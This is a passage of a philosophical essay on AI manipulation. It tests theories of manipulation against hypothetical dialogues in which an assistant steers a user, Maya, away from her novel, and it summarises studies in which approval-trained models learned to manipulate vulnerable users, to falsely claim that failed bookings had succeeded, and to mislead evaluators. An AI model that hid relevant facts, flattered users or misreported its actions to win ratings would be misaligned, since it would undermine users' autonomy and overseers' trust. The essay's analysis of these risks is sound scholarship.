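Under the influencer's standard, some of these verdicts depend on facts that Maya could hardly discover. In the one-sided dialogue, the assistant manipulates her by leaving out the editor's request if it thinks the request is important, but not if it sincerely thinks the request is a distraction. Maya reads the same words and lacks the same fact either way. Noggle acknowledges that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone has acted manipulatively, and suggests that people examine their own intentions instead.

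In the dialogue with the undisclosed purpose, the operator might honestly believe that its games and courses are good for Maya. It would still have hidden something relevant, because advice from a company that profits from it deserves more scrutiny. An operator that hides its purpose to avoid that scrutiny is trying to lead her into what it would itself consider an error, even if it is right about what would make her life go well.

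Judging the process identifies Maya's errors, but they don't show that anyone manipulated her. She could have overlooked the editor's request or put too much weight on a rejection without anyone's influence. Noggle distinguishes manipulation from such accidents by the influencer's aim. In the unplanned drift, the assistant's replies shaped Maya's mistake over many months, but nobody intended it. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent.

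## Can an AI manipulate without intending to?

Most of the accounts so far require a manipulator with an aim, so the comparisons assumed that an assistant or its operator can intend things. In the case of unplanned drift, nobody aimed to lower Maya's ambitions. The lack of an aim may not matter if the fault lies in how an influencer chooses a method, because people can choose carelessly without planning to mislead anyone.

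### Indifference to reasons

Klenk builds his account on cases that Noggle's definition seems to miss. In the cases he calls hijacking, the manipulator relies on the target's mind working properly. One politician makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents, because he expects their anger to win him undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he isn't trying to give his opponents a faulty emotion. Another politician notices that voters care about the environment and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. The voters' resulting beliefs are well supported, but she doesn't care about the environment herself.

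A defender of Noggle could say that these voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this is nearly circular, since manipulation would then be getting someone to break a norm against being manipulated. He thinks the politician herself breaks a norm about how to influence people, but Noggle's definition covers only norms for the target.

Klenk's paternalism case is the school cafeteria manager described earlier. Pupils who take the salad because it is at eye level choose it for a poor reason, but the manager isn't trying to make them reason poorly. He wants them to eat salad and at most accepts their poor reasoning as a side effect. Klenk adds that a manager who did want pupils to reason poorly would seem neither more nor less manipulative.

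Klenk concludes that manipulators are people who fail to choose their method for its power to reveal reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons, in his sense, if it makes people more likely to do what reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion. He compares manipulation with Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A manipulator may still give good reasons when they work, just as a bullshitter may happen to say true things.

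Klenk's norm has two conditions, and anyone who breaks either one manipulates. The influencer must be someone who would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target, and the method must reveal them. Klenk added the second condition because of an imagined case in which you can influence Mr Spock, the logical alien from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the question of what you would have done otherwise never arises, yet Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him. The second condition doesn't seem to help, since proofs meet it too. It also has the unwelcome result that a teacher who tries hard to explain a theorem but only confuses the class counts as a manipulator.

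Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation more simply, as influence that aims to be effective but whose method was not chosen to reveal reasons. Under this definition, the confusing teacher no longer counts as manipulative, because she chose her explanation to make the theorem clear.

Gorin gives a closely related account of his own in *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation* (2014), where he holds that manipulative influence does not track reasons. A friend who urges you to take a job would stop if the job turned out to be a bad one, whereas a recruiter on commission might carry on. Klenk objects to a similar view, which says that to avoid manipulating, influencers must care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a drug's real benefits may not care about the interests of everyone who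 walks past, but does not manipulate them.

It is hard to see, though, why the marketer is innocent if the environmental politician is a manipulator. Both give good reasons to get something they want. Klenk could say that the politician would have switched to bad arguments if those had won more votes, and that the marketer would have refused a misleading poster that sold more. The two would then differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances. This is very hard to establish about a person but easier to study in an AI system, because researchers can run the same conversation many times and vary which kinds of argument succeed.

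### Recklessness and hidden motives

Marcia Baron also thinks that people can manipulate without intending to. In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), she borrows the term "mens rea" from criminal law, where it means the state of mind that a crime requires. In her view, it is enough that manipulators aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this and would be hurt by the suggestion that she did.

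Baron's view changes the verdict on the ill-timed dialogue. On the other accounts, the verdict depended on whether the assistant chose the night of the rejection for its effect. If recklessness is enough, the assistant also manipulated Maya if it knew she was distressed and pressed on without caring whether this distorted her judgement.

But Baron's reckless manipulator still wants something from the target, and so does Joan, even if she won't admit it. Their cases show that manipulators need not know what they are doing. The claim that something with no aims at all can manipulate needs further argument.

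### Five positions on machines

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, Noggle and Renzo all hold that manipulation requires intention. If AI systems have no intentions, they do not manipulate anyone, though people can use them to manipulate others. This position keeps attention on the people who can be held accountable, but it is hard to apply to cases in which those people meant no harm. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) imagines an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm learns to show people propaganda for an armed uprising, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers enjoy it, and others are appalled but cannot look away. The engineer did not foresee this. Something seems to have manipulated the viewers, though apparently no person did.

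One reply is that some AI systems do have intentions. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them. By that standard, the chatbots with hidden incentives in the experiments described earlier intended to steer people. Others think that intention requires consciousness, or an understanding that language models lack. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that avoids this dispute. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

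Suppose Maya were certain to give a high rating whatever the assistant said. If the assistant would then stop encouraging her to rest, it had been encouraging her in order to get the rating. If it would continue out of a habit acquired in training, it had no such intention. The unplanned drift could involve either kind of system, and Maya would read the same words in both cases.

On a more relaxed view, which Klenk associates with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, we may speak as if AI systems manipulate, much as we say that a plant wants light. This avoids claims about machine minds. But calling something manipulative is usually a complaint, and anyone who uses the word in this loose sense still has to explain what the complaint is.

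Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson reject the idea that talk of unintended manipulation is only loose. On their account, manipulation must bypass reason but need not be intended. Those terms alone would count too many cases as manipulation. In one of their examples, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and a desire to get drunk overwhelms him. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour's tendency to bypass reason must help explain why the behaviour occurs. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, whereas the Instagram algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to.

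This condition gives the right answer in Daniel's case, but it may still be too broad. Babies probably evolved to cry as they do because adults respond before they have thought about it, and hardly anyone seriously accuses a newborn of manipulation. The account also relies on the idea of bypassing reason, which is hard to define. Maya reads every reply and thinks about it, so the assistant bypasses her reason only in the weak sense in which tone or wording can.

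Klenk's account can also be applied without reference to intentions if we consider a method's function instead. A video site's recommendations have the function of keeping people on the site, and they are manipulative if revealing reasons is no part of that function. Klenk raises the worry that all generative AI might then be manipulative. A model that only predicts text produces words because they are likely, rather than because they reveal reasons.

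He has a partial answer, since his account applies only to influence directed at a goal, and predicting the next word is not a goal concerning the reader. This helps less with assistants trained on people's ratings, since their replies do result from an effect on readers. Whether the replies are manipulative depends on what raters reward. Revealing reasons to readers helps explain why the assistant writes as it does if raters reward answers for making things clear, but not if they reward whatever is pleasant to read.

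The last position is that the designer is to blame. Klenk takes an example from Harry Brignull, who catalogues deceptive web designs. Some software tests several versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells the most. A company that uses it may end up with a page full of tricks that nobody there chose, and Klenk would say that the company manipulates its customers by not caring how the page works. But carelessness requires that someone could have known better. If Maya's developers had taken every reasonable precaution and the drift had happened anyway, there would be no manipulation on this position, even though her months with the assistant would have been the same.

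We can separate who manipulates from who is responsible. We can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite without saying that the owner did the biting. Similarly, Pepp and colleagues hold that the algorithm is the manipulator and that the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) goes further and proposes that people can be manipulated without anyone manipulating them. On this proposal, people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and technology can make injustice possible. Maya could then be manipulated without a manipulator, but only if someone can say what injustice she suffered.

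The table no longer assumes that the assistant can intend things, except where it says so.

| Dialogue | Klenk: chosen for something other than revealing reasons? | Baron: an aim pursued recklessly? | Pepp and colleagues: does bypassing reason explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No |
| One-sided | Yes | Yes, if the assistant has aims | Only if leaving out facts bypasses reason |
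| Ill-timed | Only if the night's effect explains the timing | Yes, if it had aims, knew of her distress and did not care | Only if the night's effect explains the timing |
| Openly pressing | Yes | Yes, if the assistant has aims | Yes |
| Undisclosed purpose | Yes, even if the advice is good | Yes, by the operator | Only if the steering bypasses reason |
| Unplanned drift | Yes, judged by function | Not clearly, though the developers may be reckless | Yes, in the weak sense of bypassing |

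### What a reward for satisfaction favours

The drift seems easier to understand as a training problem. Suppose that Maya's assistant learns only from how satisfied she says she is, on a scale from 0 to 10. If she keeps writing, there is a 30 per cent chance that things go well and she reports 9, and a 70 per cent chance that they don't and she reports 4. If the assistant persuades her to want less, she reports 8.

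| What the assistant does | Average report |
|---|---|
| Leaves her ambition alone | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 |
| Helps her so well that it doubles her chance of success | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 |
| Persuades her to want less | 8 |

Persuading her to give up the novel scores 2.5 points higher than leaving her ambition alone, even though her best possible outcome is to go on writing and succeed. It also scores higher than excellent editorial help. If p is her chance of success, writing earns 9p + 4(1 − p), which reaches the 8 points for persuading her only when p is 0.8. The reward therefore favours talking her out of the novel unless her chance of success is at least 80%.

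Training makes replies that earned high ratings more likely. If the assistant persuades Maya to lower her ambition in a proportion q of such conversations and otherwise leaves it alone, the average report is 5.5 + 2.5q, which rises as q goes from 0 to 1. A small accidental tendency to say "you could take a break from it" therefore earns slightly better ratings, and training strengthens it. This can happen without the developers writing down "lower her ambitions" or even thinking of it.

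The reward also compares numbers that aren't comparable, like the totals in the earlier example with two sets of weights. Maya's 5.5 comes from when she still cared a great deal about achievement, and her 8 from after she came to care less about it. A training process that receives only the numbers compares them regardless of this change.

Developers could instead ask how Maya would have rated the quieter life by her original values. If she would have given it a 4, writing would score 1.5 points higher. But the assistant would have no reason to support any change in what she values, even one a wise friend would welcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining good behaviour for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each either rewarded some influence that people would not want or made the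 system too cautious.

The assistant in the example may be right about Maya. If a quieter life is better for her, her 8 may be accurate. But the reward would favour the same replies if that life were worse for her, as long as she didn't notice.

### Models trained on approval

Experiments suggest that an AI can manipulate without intending to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted emotional support, and others wanted help with a booking. The models reliably learned to win approval by harmful means, such as encouraging a user's self-destructive habits or claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

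Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and used the tactics mainly on them, while treating everyone else properly. Nobody had instructed the models to look for vulnerable people. A developer who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, so the study is better evidence that such a reward can lead to manipulation than of how often it does.

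Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were correct. Evaluators with limited time approved wrong answers more often, by 24 per cent on questions about a text and 18 per cent on programming problems. The researchers had not asked for persuasive wrong answers. But these tasks had correct answers, so the evaluators could discover their mistakes in a way that Maya cannot.

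OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a public update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had held flattery in check. The model had begun to validate doubts and urge impulsive actions in ways the company did not intend. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like it. This is close to what Baron means by recklessness, although the company aimed to please its users and not to change their minds.

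More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found similar evidence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort someone's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not authentically their own, or prompt actions that conflict with their values. Users approved more often of conversations with more of this potential. This is a correlation, and the researchers measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. Still, training a model on those ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to change what people value.

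These results make the carelessness position more demanding. The first developers to train on user approval could plausibly say that they did not foresee such results, but developers can no longer say this if they train the same way now, after warnings have been published, and don't check how the model gets its ratings.

### Adviser, friend, therapist or advocate

What counts as care may depend on who is giving the advice. Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), holds that the wrong of manipulation depends partly on the terms of the relationship. When a market trader feigns reluctance to sell at your price, you both understand that this is part of bargaining, but a friend who did the same when selling you a car would be treating you as a customer without telling you.

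Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe four functions that people expect relationships to serve in different degrees: care, fair exchange, hierarchy and sexual partnership. Research on these expectations found that Americans judge neglecting someone's emotional needs more harshly in relationships with strong norms of care, such as friendship, and refusing a reasonable order more harshly at work. Reinecke and colleagues think these norms may not apply to AI systems. They assume that an AI friend has no needs of its own, and a fair exchange with it involves the company behind it as a third party.

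Maya's assistant could play at least four roles. An adviser should mention the important considerations on both sides and declare any interest in the outcome, so leaving out the editor's request is a clear breach. A friend may be blunter and more partial, and may even nag, but friends usually earn this freedom by knowing someone for years and sharing some of the consequences. An assistant that loses nothing if Maya is unhappy has a weaker claim to that freedom.

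A therapist expects to meet people in distress, so talking to Maya on the night of the rejection would be normal. But a therapist should also be restrained in advising her how to live, and should pay attention to whether the sessions are helping her over time. A good therapist who noticed that every bad evening ended with permission to stop writing would raise it with her. The drift therefore violates the norms of therapy more clearly than those of friendship.

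We accept one-sided argument from a lawyer in court because everyone knows which side the lawyer is on, and an opponent answers. The openly pressing assistant says which side it is on, but only Maya argues for the novel, and she is getting tired. The one-sided assistant argues like an advocate while appearing to be an adviser.

Klenk says that lovers and parents manipulate people even where nobody expects them to lay out reasons, and that context affects only whether this is wrong. His view avoids two problems with letting the terms of a relationship settle what counts as manipulation. An operator could make almost anything innocent by writing suitable terms, and the account would miss manipulation between strangers, who have no terms to break. He thinks manipulating children becomes less acceptable as they become better able to respond to reasons, which suggests that manipulating an adult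 who seeks advice would be hard to justify.

Maya never chose a role for the assistant. She may want it to be an adviser on Monday and a friend on Thursday. The safest rule is probably for it to follow the strictest norm she could reasonably be relying on. It can comfort her like a friend and still mention the editor, as an adviser should.

### The norms that developers have published

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may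 not instruct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example through false urgency.

These norms draw on nearly every account of manipulation. The rule about relevant emotion resembles Noggle's account, and the question about disclosure comes from the same idea as the hidden-influence account. The disclosure test works well for the one-sided dialogue, since an assistant would be uncomfortable telling Maya that it had left out the editor to get her to stop writing. It is less useful for the unplanned drift, because an assistant that believes it has been kind every evening has nothing it would be embarrassed to disclose.

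OpenAI has put more weight on agendas. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it asked its models to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them with an agenda. The 2025 Model Spec counted concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering, which directly covers the one-sided dialogue. But a rule against having an agenda also misses the drift, which may involve no agenda.

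The version of 29 October 2026 may do better. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant can fail at this unintentionally, so the drift would count as a failure whatever the assistant's aims. Another value, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, which makes the assistant's role matter. However, Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that the document now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", and so no longer refers to it by its usual role.

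The practical change may be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and complains that several principles already settle many of its new examples. Such examples give little guidance for a case like Maya's, where the more comforting reply is not the more candid one.

Anthropic and OpenAI say similar things about users' own values. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself, and to avoid fostering reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Both instructions are clear as long as a person's values stay the same. When a conversation may change them, the developer also has to say whether the model should serve the earlier or the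 later values.

Memory makes this harder. The new Model Spec has a section on how past conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's preferences. After six months of drift, Maya's history would include many evenings when she said she was glad to leave the book alone. A model that consulted this history in good faith would find strong evidence that she wants a quieter life, but much of that evidence would reflect the model's own influence. It would need to give more weight to what she said before it began advising her, or to what she says on days when it hasn't just comforted her.

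A written norm also affects a model's behaviour only as far as training instils it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. If developers write a rule against manipulation and then reward satisfaction, the model learns from both. In the GPT-4o update, the ratings weakened the signals that were supposed to restrain the model. To prevent the drift, developers need to check not only whether their documents forbid manipulation in a single reply, but also which behaviour their rewards favour over months of conversation.

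## Can an argument made only of true statements manipulate?

A rule against false statements would not rule out the one-sided dialogue, in which the assistant tells Maya only true things that favour a quieter life. Gorin concluded that good reasons and sound arguments can manipulate, but the influencers in his cases hide their aims. A harder case is a speaker who believes the conclusion and argues for it honestly but leaves something out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that this can be manipulation too.

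In Breakey's example, Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She accepts that the facts are true but doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant. Breakey thinks she manipulates Bob anyway, because she decides which facts he can reason with and counts on him not to notice.

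### Breakey's five conditions

Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions, all of which must hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the one-sided dialogue meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive aim | The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis | Yes, if an assistant can have aims |
| Sincere thesis | The speaker holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable | Uncertain |
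| Misleading evidence | The speaker knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis | Yes |
| Deliberate suppression | The speaker chooses not to mention it, out of concern that it would mislead the listener | Uncertain |
| Innocent expectations | The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission | Yes, since Maya asked for advice and had no warning |

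Someone can try to persuade a person who already agrees with them. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually easier between people who agree, because the discussion looks cooperative. Maya already had doubts about her novel, so an assistant that strengthened those doubts might not seem to be arguing for anything.

The assistant's sincerity is harder to establish. If it would argue just as fluently that a keener novelist should carry on, it is doubtful that it holds either view. Its argument would then fall outside Breakey's definition, but Breakey says that an argument which avoids one of his conditions may still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons. A speaker who knows that the thesis is false is misleading the listener. One who has no opinion and suppresses the evidence is close to the bullshitter in Klenk's comparison. The speaker's motive can also be worse than the one Breakey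 describes. Anna thinks the facts would lead Bob astray, whereas an assistant might hide the editor's request because it recognises that the request is a good reason to keep writing.

It is hard to show that a model deliberately suppressed something, because its reply can omit the editor for several reasons. The model may have considered the request in its written reasoning and dropped it. The operator may have told it not to encourage ambitious projects, in which case the operator made the choice. There may also have been no decision to suppress anything, because training left the model with a habit of leaving out whatever complicates its advice or because the reply was just short.

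One test is to reverse the fact and run the conversation again. Suppose the editor has written to say that she does not want to see another version. If the assistant now mentions the editor nearly every time, that would be good evidence that it systematically selects facts by the conclusion they support rather than by their importance, though not that it does so deliberately.

### Facts, arguments and ideals of life

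Breakey makes an exception for leaving out something that the listener is already known to be aware of. A speaker who does this is not plausibly manipulating anyone, because the listener can bring it up. Maya knows about the editor's request, so on Breakey's account the most obvious omission in the one-sided dialogue may not count as manipulation.

The exception is less convincing for advice than for debate. People often ask for advice when they know the facts but can't tell which ones matter. Maya trusts her adviser, so she may take its silence about the editor as advice too. The exception also may not cover her happiness on writing days. She lived through those days, but an assistant that has talked to her for months could have noticed a pattern she had missed.

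Breakey includes omitted arguments, concepts and anything else the speaker knows that the listener could be expected to find relevant, so the omitted item need not be a fact about Maya's life. The assistant might leave out the argument that rejections of earlier drafts are weak evidence about a much better one, or the distinction between wanting to write and wanting to be published, which could help Maya see that she already has most of what she wants. It might also leave out an ideal of life, such as the view that devotion to a craft is worthwhile even if nobody buys the result.

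A missing fact would affect what she expects from each life, but these omissions may affect her view of her own good more, because a new ideal can change what she thinks a life is for. She also can't bring up an ideal she has never come across. The teachers of the orphan who trained as a monk kept more from him than any single fact if they avoided describing other lives because he might have liked them.

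Breakey's definition does not quite cover suppressing an ideal, because he requires the suppressed item to be factually correct, and an ideal is not correct in the way that a date is. The definition could reasonably be extended to ideals that the speaker regards as defensible and expects this listener to care about. Without those restrictions, an assistant that has learned from centuries of moral philosophy would count as suppressing something in every reply.

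### Three grounds of wrongness and three objections

Breakey thinks rational manipulation wrongs the listener in three ways. First, it violates consent, because people normally want to judge a thesis by all the evidence they would consider relevant, and a speaker can't assume they agree to go without some of it. Second, persuaders benefit from seeming to give a full and frank case. Third, Breakey says the practice fails a "sunlight test", because it would not work if the listener understood it.

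It also violates epistemic autonomy, which is a person's standing to think things through for themselves. Anna decides that Bob can't be trusted with certain facts and substitutes her own reasoning for his. Even if her conclusion is true, his belief in it is fragile because he hasn't seen the evidence against it. He has also lost the chance to make a mistake and learn from it. Maya might likewise reach a correct view of her life but abandon it the next time the editor writes, because she never worked out why the request shouldn't change her mind.

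The third ground is personal autonomy, a person's authority to run their own life, which does not depend on how well they reason. An adviser with far better judgement than Maya's still has no right to decide how she lives, and choices she bases on reasons someone else has selected are less fully her own. Breakey adds that choosing what to learn, and from whom, is part of running one's life. This ground is especially strong for beliefs about one's own good, because so many later choices depend on them.

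A speaker who withholds evidence protects their own beliefs from criticism as well as the listener's, which is a further problem when the speaker could be wrong. If the assistant had mentioned the editor, Maya might have explained why the request meant so much to her, and the assistant could have discovered its own mistake.

Breakey answers three objections. One is that we tolerate plenty of non-rational influence, such as jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertisements, so objecting to a selective argument seems inconsistent. He replies that people can step back from a jingle and think, but stepping back from a selective argument doesn't help when the selection has already shaped the material they think with. People also expect advertisements to influence them this way and can often avoid them.

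Another objection is that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and can look for more information. Breakey replies that listeners don't know what they don't know, and that lying is wrong even when a diligent victim could have discovered the truth. The objection is stronger when the speaker is an AI assistant rather than Anna, because Maya could type "What is the case for going on?" and probably get a good answer within seconds. But she has to suspect that there is more to say before she would ask, and an assistant that sounds thorough gives her little reason to.

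The last objection is that true beliefs matter more than how people acquire them. Breakey allows that this might decide rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. In ordinary life, however, we do not think good results alone justify overriding someone's consent and autonomy. He also points out that people tend to overestimate their own rationality, so they will think such interference is justified more often than it is. This warning applies especially when the supposed truth is about how someone else should live.

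### Rational persuasion that is still wrong

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, arrive at a similar conclusion without needing to call the influence manipulation. On their account, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
3. B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons.
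4. A intends all of this.

Mitchell and Douglas define a reason as a fact that really does count in favour of the attitude, and A must state it explicitly. Threats and bribes do not qualify. The third condition excludes lucky accidents. Suppose you phone a friend to explain that her old handset is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but your voice sounds so faint that she decides to buy a new one. You gave her reasons and she changed her mind, yet you did not persuade her. They claim only that the four conditions are sufficient for rational persuasion, so that nobody can dismiss their examples as something else.

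They then list five features that can make influence a pro tanto wrong:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It induces a mistake.
- It treats the person as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It leads to harm.
- It comes from someone who lacks the standing to exert it.

Mitchell and Douglas describe three kinds of case that meet all four conditions and also have some of these features. In a case from Claudia Mills, a politician talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, without telling the group that he plans to cut AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every rally. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he leaves out whatever would lose him votes, rather than choosing topics by what each audience cares about most. They argue that this misleads his listeners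 and treats them as tools for getting elected.

Another kind of case depends on whether the speaker has the standing to offer an argument. Bertha is deciding whether to end an unplanned pregnancy when Alice, an acquaintance, offers excellent arguments that Bertha did not ask for. Alice may speak too early, before Bertha has had time to think, or too late, after Bertha has decided, or the two may not be close enough. In the last kind of case, Daphne wants Charles to believe that a closed shop is open. She tells him truthfully that it is normally open at this hour and that none of the customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure.

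Maya asked for advice, so the assistant has some standing to give it. The one-sided dialogue is closer to the politician's speeches, because the assistant chooses its points by their effect. Whether the dialogue counts as rational persuasion is less clear than Mitchell and Douglas suggest. They accept that someone who posts only selected evidence against climate change is rationally persuading readers, as long as everything posted is evidence. But they also require the persuader to change the other person's mind *only* by giving reasons. If Maya would have kept writing had the assistant mentioned how happy she was on writing days, then it changed her mind partly by leaving that out.

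Their case about standing builds on Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), which argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on matters that are theirs to decide. In Tsai's main example, as McKenna (2025) describes it in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them, but his insistence itself puts pressure on her and makes it harder for her to consider the options directly. McKenna gives the parallel case of a doctor who keeps pressing the advantages of a device but can say little about what living with it is like.

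Critics doubt that the fault lies in the persuasion itself. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, similarly says that Tsai's examples depend on factors outside rational persuasion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, agrees with him that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, it matters a great deal that Maya invited advice, though she presumably did not want the inconvenient parts removed.

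In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) agrees with Mitchell and Douglas that rational persuasion can be wrongful, but blames platforms that encourage people to trust their general reasoning on questions that need specialised knowledge. For example, someone looking for a healthier diet finds one camp that judges health by LDL cholesterol and another that uses the ratio of triglycerides to HDL. Both cite real studies. A reader without medical training can't weigh them, so their choice may depend on which camp they read first. Marin advises such readers to remain agnostic and ask a doctor.

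This applies only partly to Maya. She may overrate her ability to judge a novel's chances with publishers, and an expert could help with that, but no expert can settle what makes her life go well. Marin's point about the setting is still useful. A friend's one-sided case for giving up the novel does less damage if another friend at dinner disagrees than if Maya discusses it with nobody else. Many people consult an assistant alone, with nobody there to argue the other side and supply what it omits.

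The table applies both accounts to the six dialogues, again assuming that an assistant or its operator can intend things.

| Dialogue | Rational manipulation? | Meets the four conditions for rational persuasion? | Possible wrong-making features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | Yes | None |
| One-sided | Yes, if the assistant is sincere and omits something she lacks | Yes, unless silence counts as a means | Mistake, disrespect |
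| Ill-timed | No, if it omits nothing relevant | Only if the reasons moved her and not the distress | Lack of standing, since the timing is bad |
| Openly pressing | No, she knows which side it is on | No, tiredness does part of the work | Interference with autonomy, disrespect |
| Undisclosed purpose | Yes, if the operator believes the advice and hides its interest so that she will accept it | Yes, if the reasons are real and silence is not a means | Mistake, disrespect |
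| Unplanned drift | No, nobody chooses to suppress anything | No, nobody intends it | Harm, interference with autonomy |

### Misleading someone without deceiving them

Shlomo Cohen (2017) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that deliberately causing a false belief is not always deception. On this view, the one-sided assistant has not necessarily deceived Maya if it leaves her with a false belief. Suppose a company makes its tranquilliser pills blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers come to think them stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. The company has communicated nothing false, since a colour is not a claim. Similarly, a shop can describe the same price difference as a discount for cash instead of a surcharge for cards, so that customers wrongly conclude the shop is cheaper.

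Cohen distinguishes deception from this kind of manipulation by how the error arises. In deception, a person judges normally but from false information. In this kind of manipulation, the information is not false, but something makes the person judge it badly. "False information" includes what a remark conventionally implies as well as what it literally states, so Daphne's true statements about the shop could be deceptive on Cohen's view if, in context, they imply that it is open.

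When Maya asks whether to go on, the one-sided assistant replies with a calm list of reasons to stop. Most readers would take this reply to mean that there are no important reasons to go on. That is false, so the reply deceives Maya by what it implies, even though every sentence in it is true. If the assistant had begun with "Here are some reasons to stop", the reply would not have had this implication. Maya might still treat the list as complete, but that would be her own error of judgement, and Cohen could at most call the reply manipulative.

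Cohen holds that deception is pro tanto wrong and manipulation is not. He regards the duty not to communicate falsehoods as a negative duty. A duty to make sure that other people judge well would be positive, and so weaker, or may not exist. But he accepts that context can make a positive duty just as demanding as a negative one. Giving advice seems to be such a context, because someone who agrees to help Maya decide has taken on some responsibility for how well she decides.

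Cohen also shows that too much information can mislead. A doctor can tell a patient the whole truth, and nothing false, in so much detail that the patient misunderstands the treatment. Similarly, an assistant could mention the editor as item 31 in a list of 40 considerations. Breakey would call this suppression if the assistant placed the editor there so that Maya would overlook it.

### The case for calling it persuasion

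A defender of the one-sided assistant can point out that Maya still has every reason she had before the conversation, including the editor's request, and now has some additional true ones. The assistant told her nothing false and did not interfere with her reasoning. If she then changes her mind because of those reasons, she seems to have been rationally persuaded.

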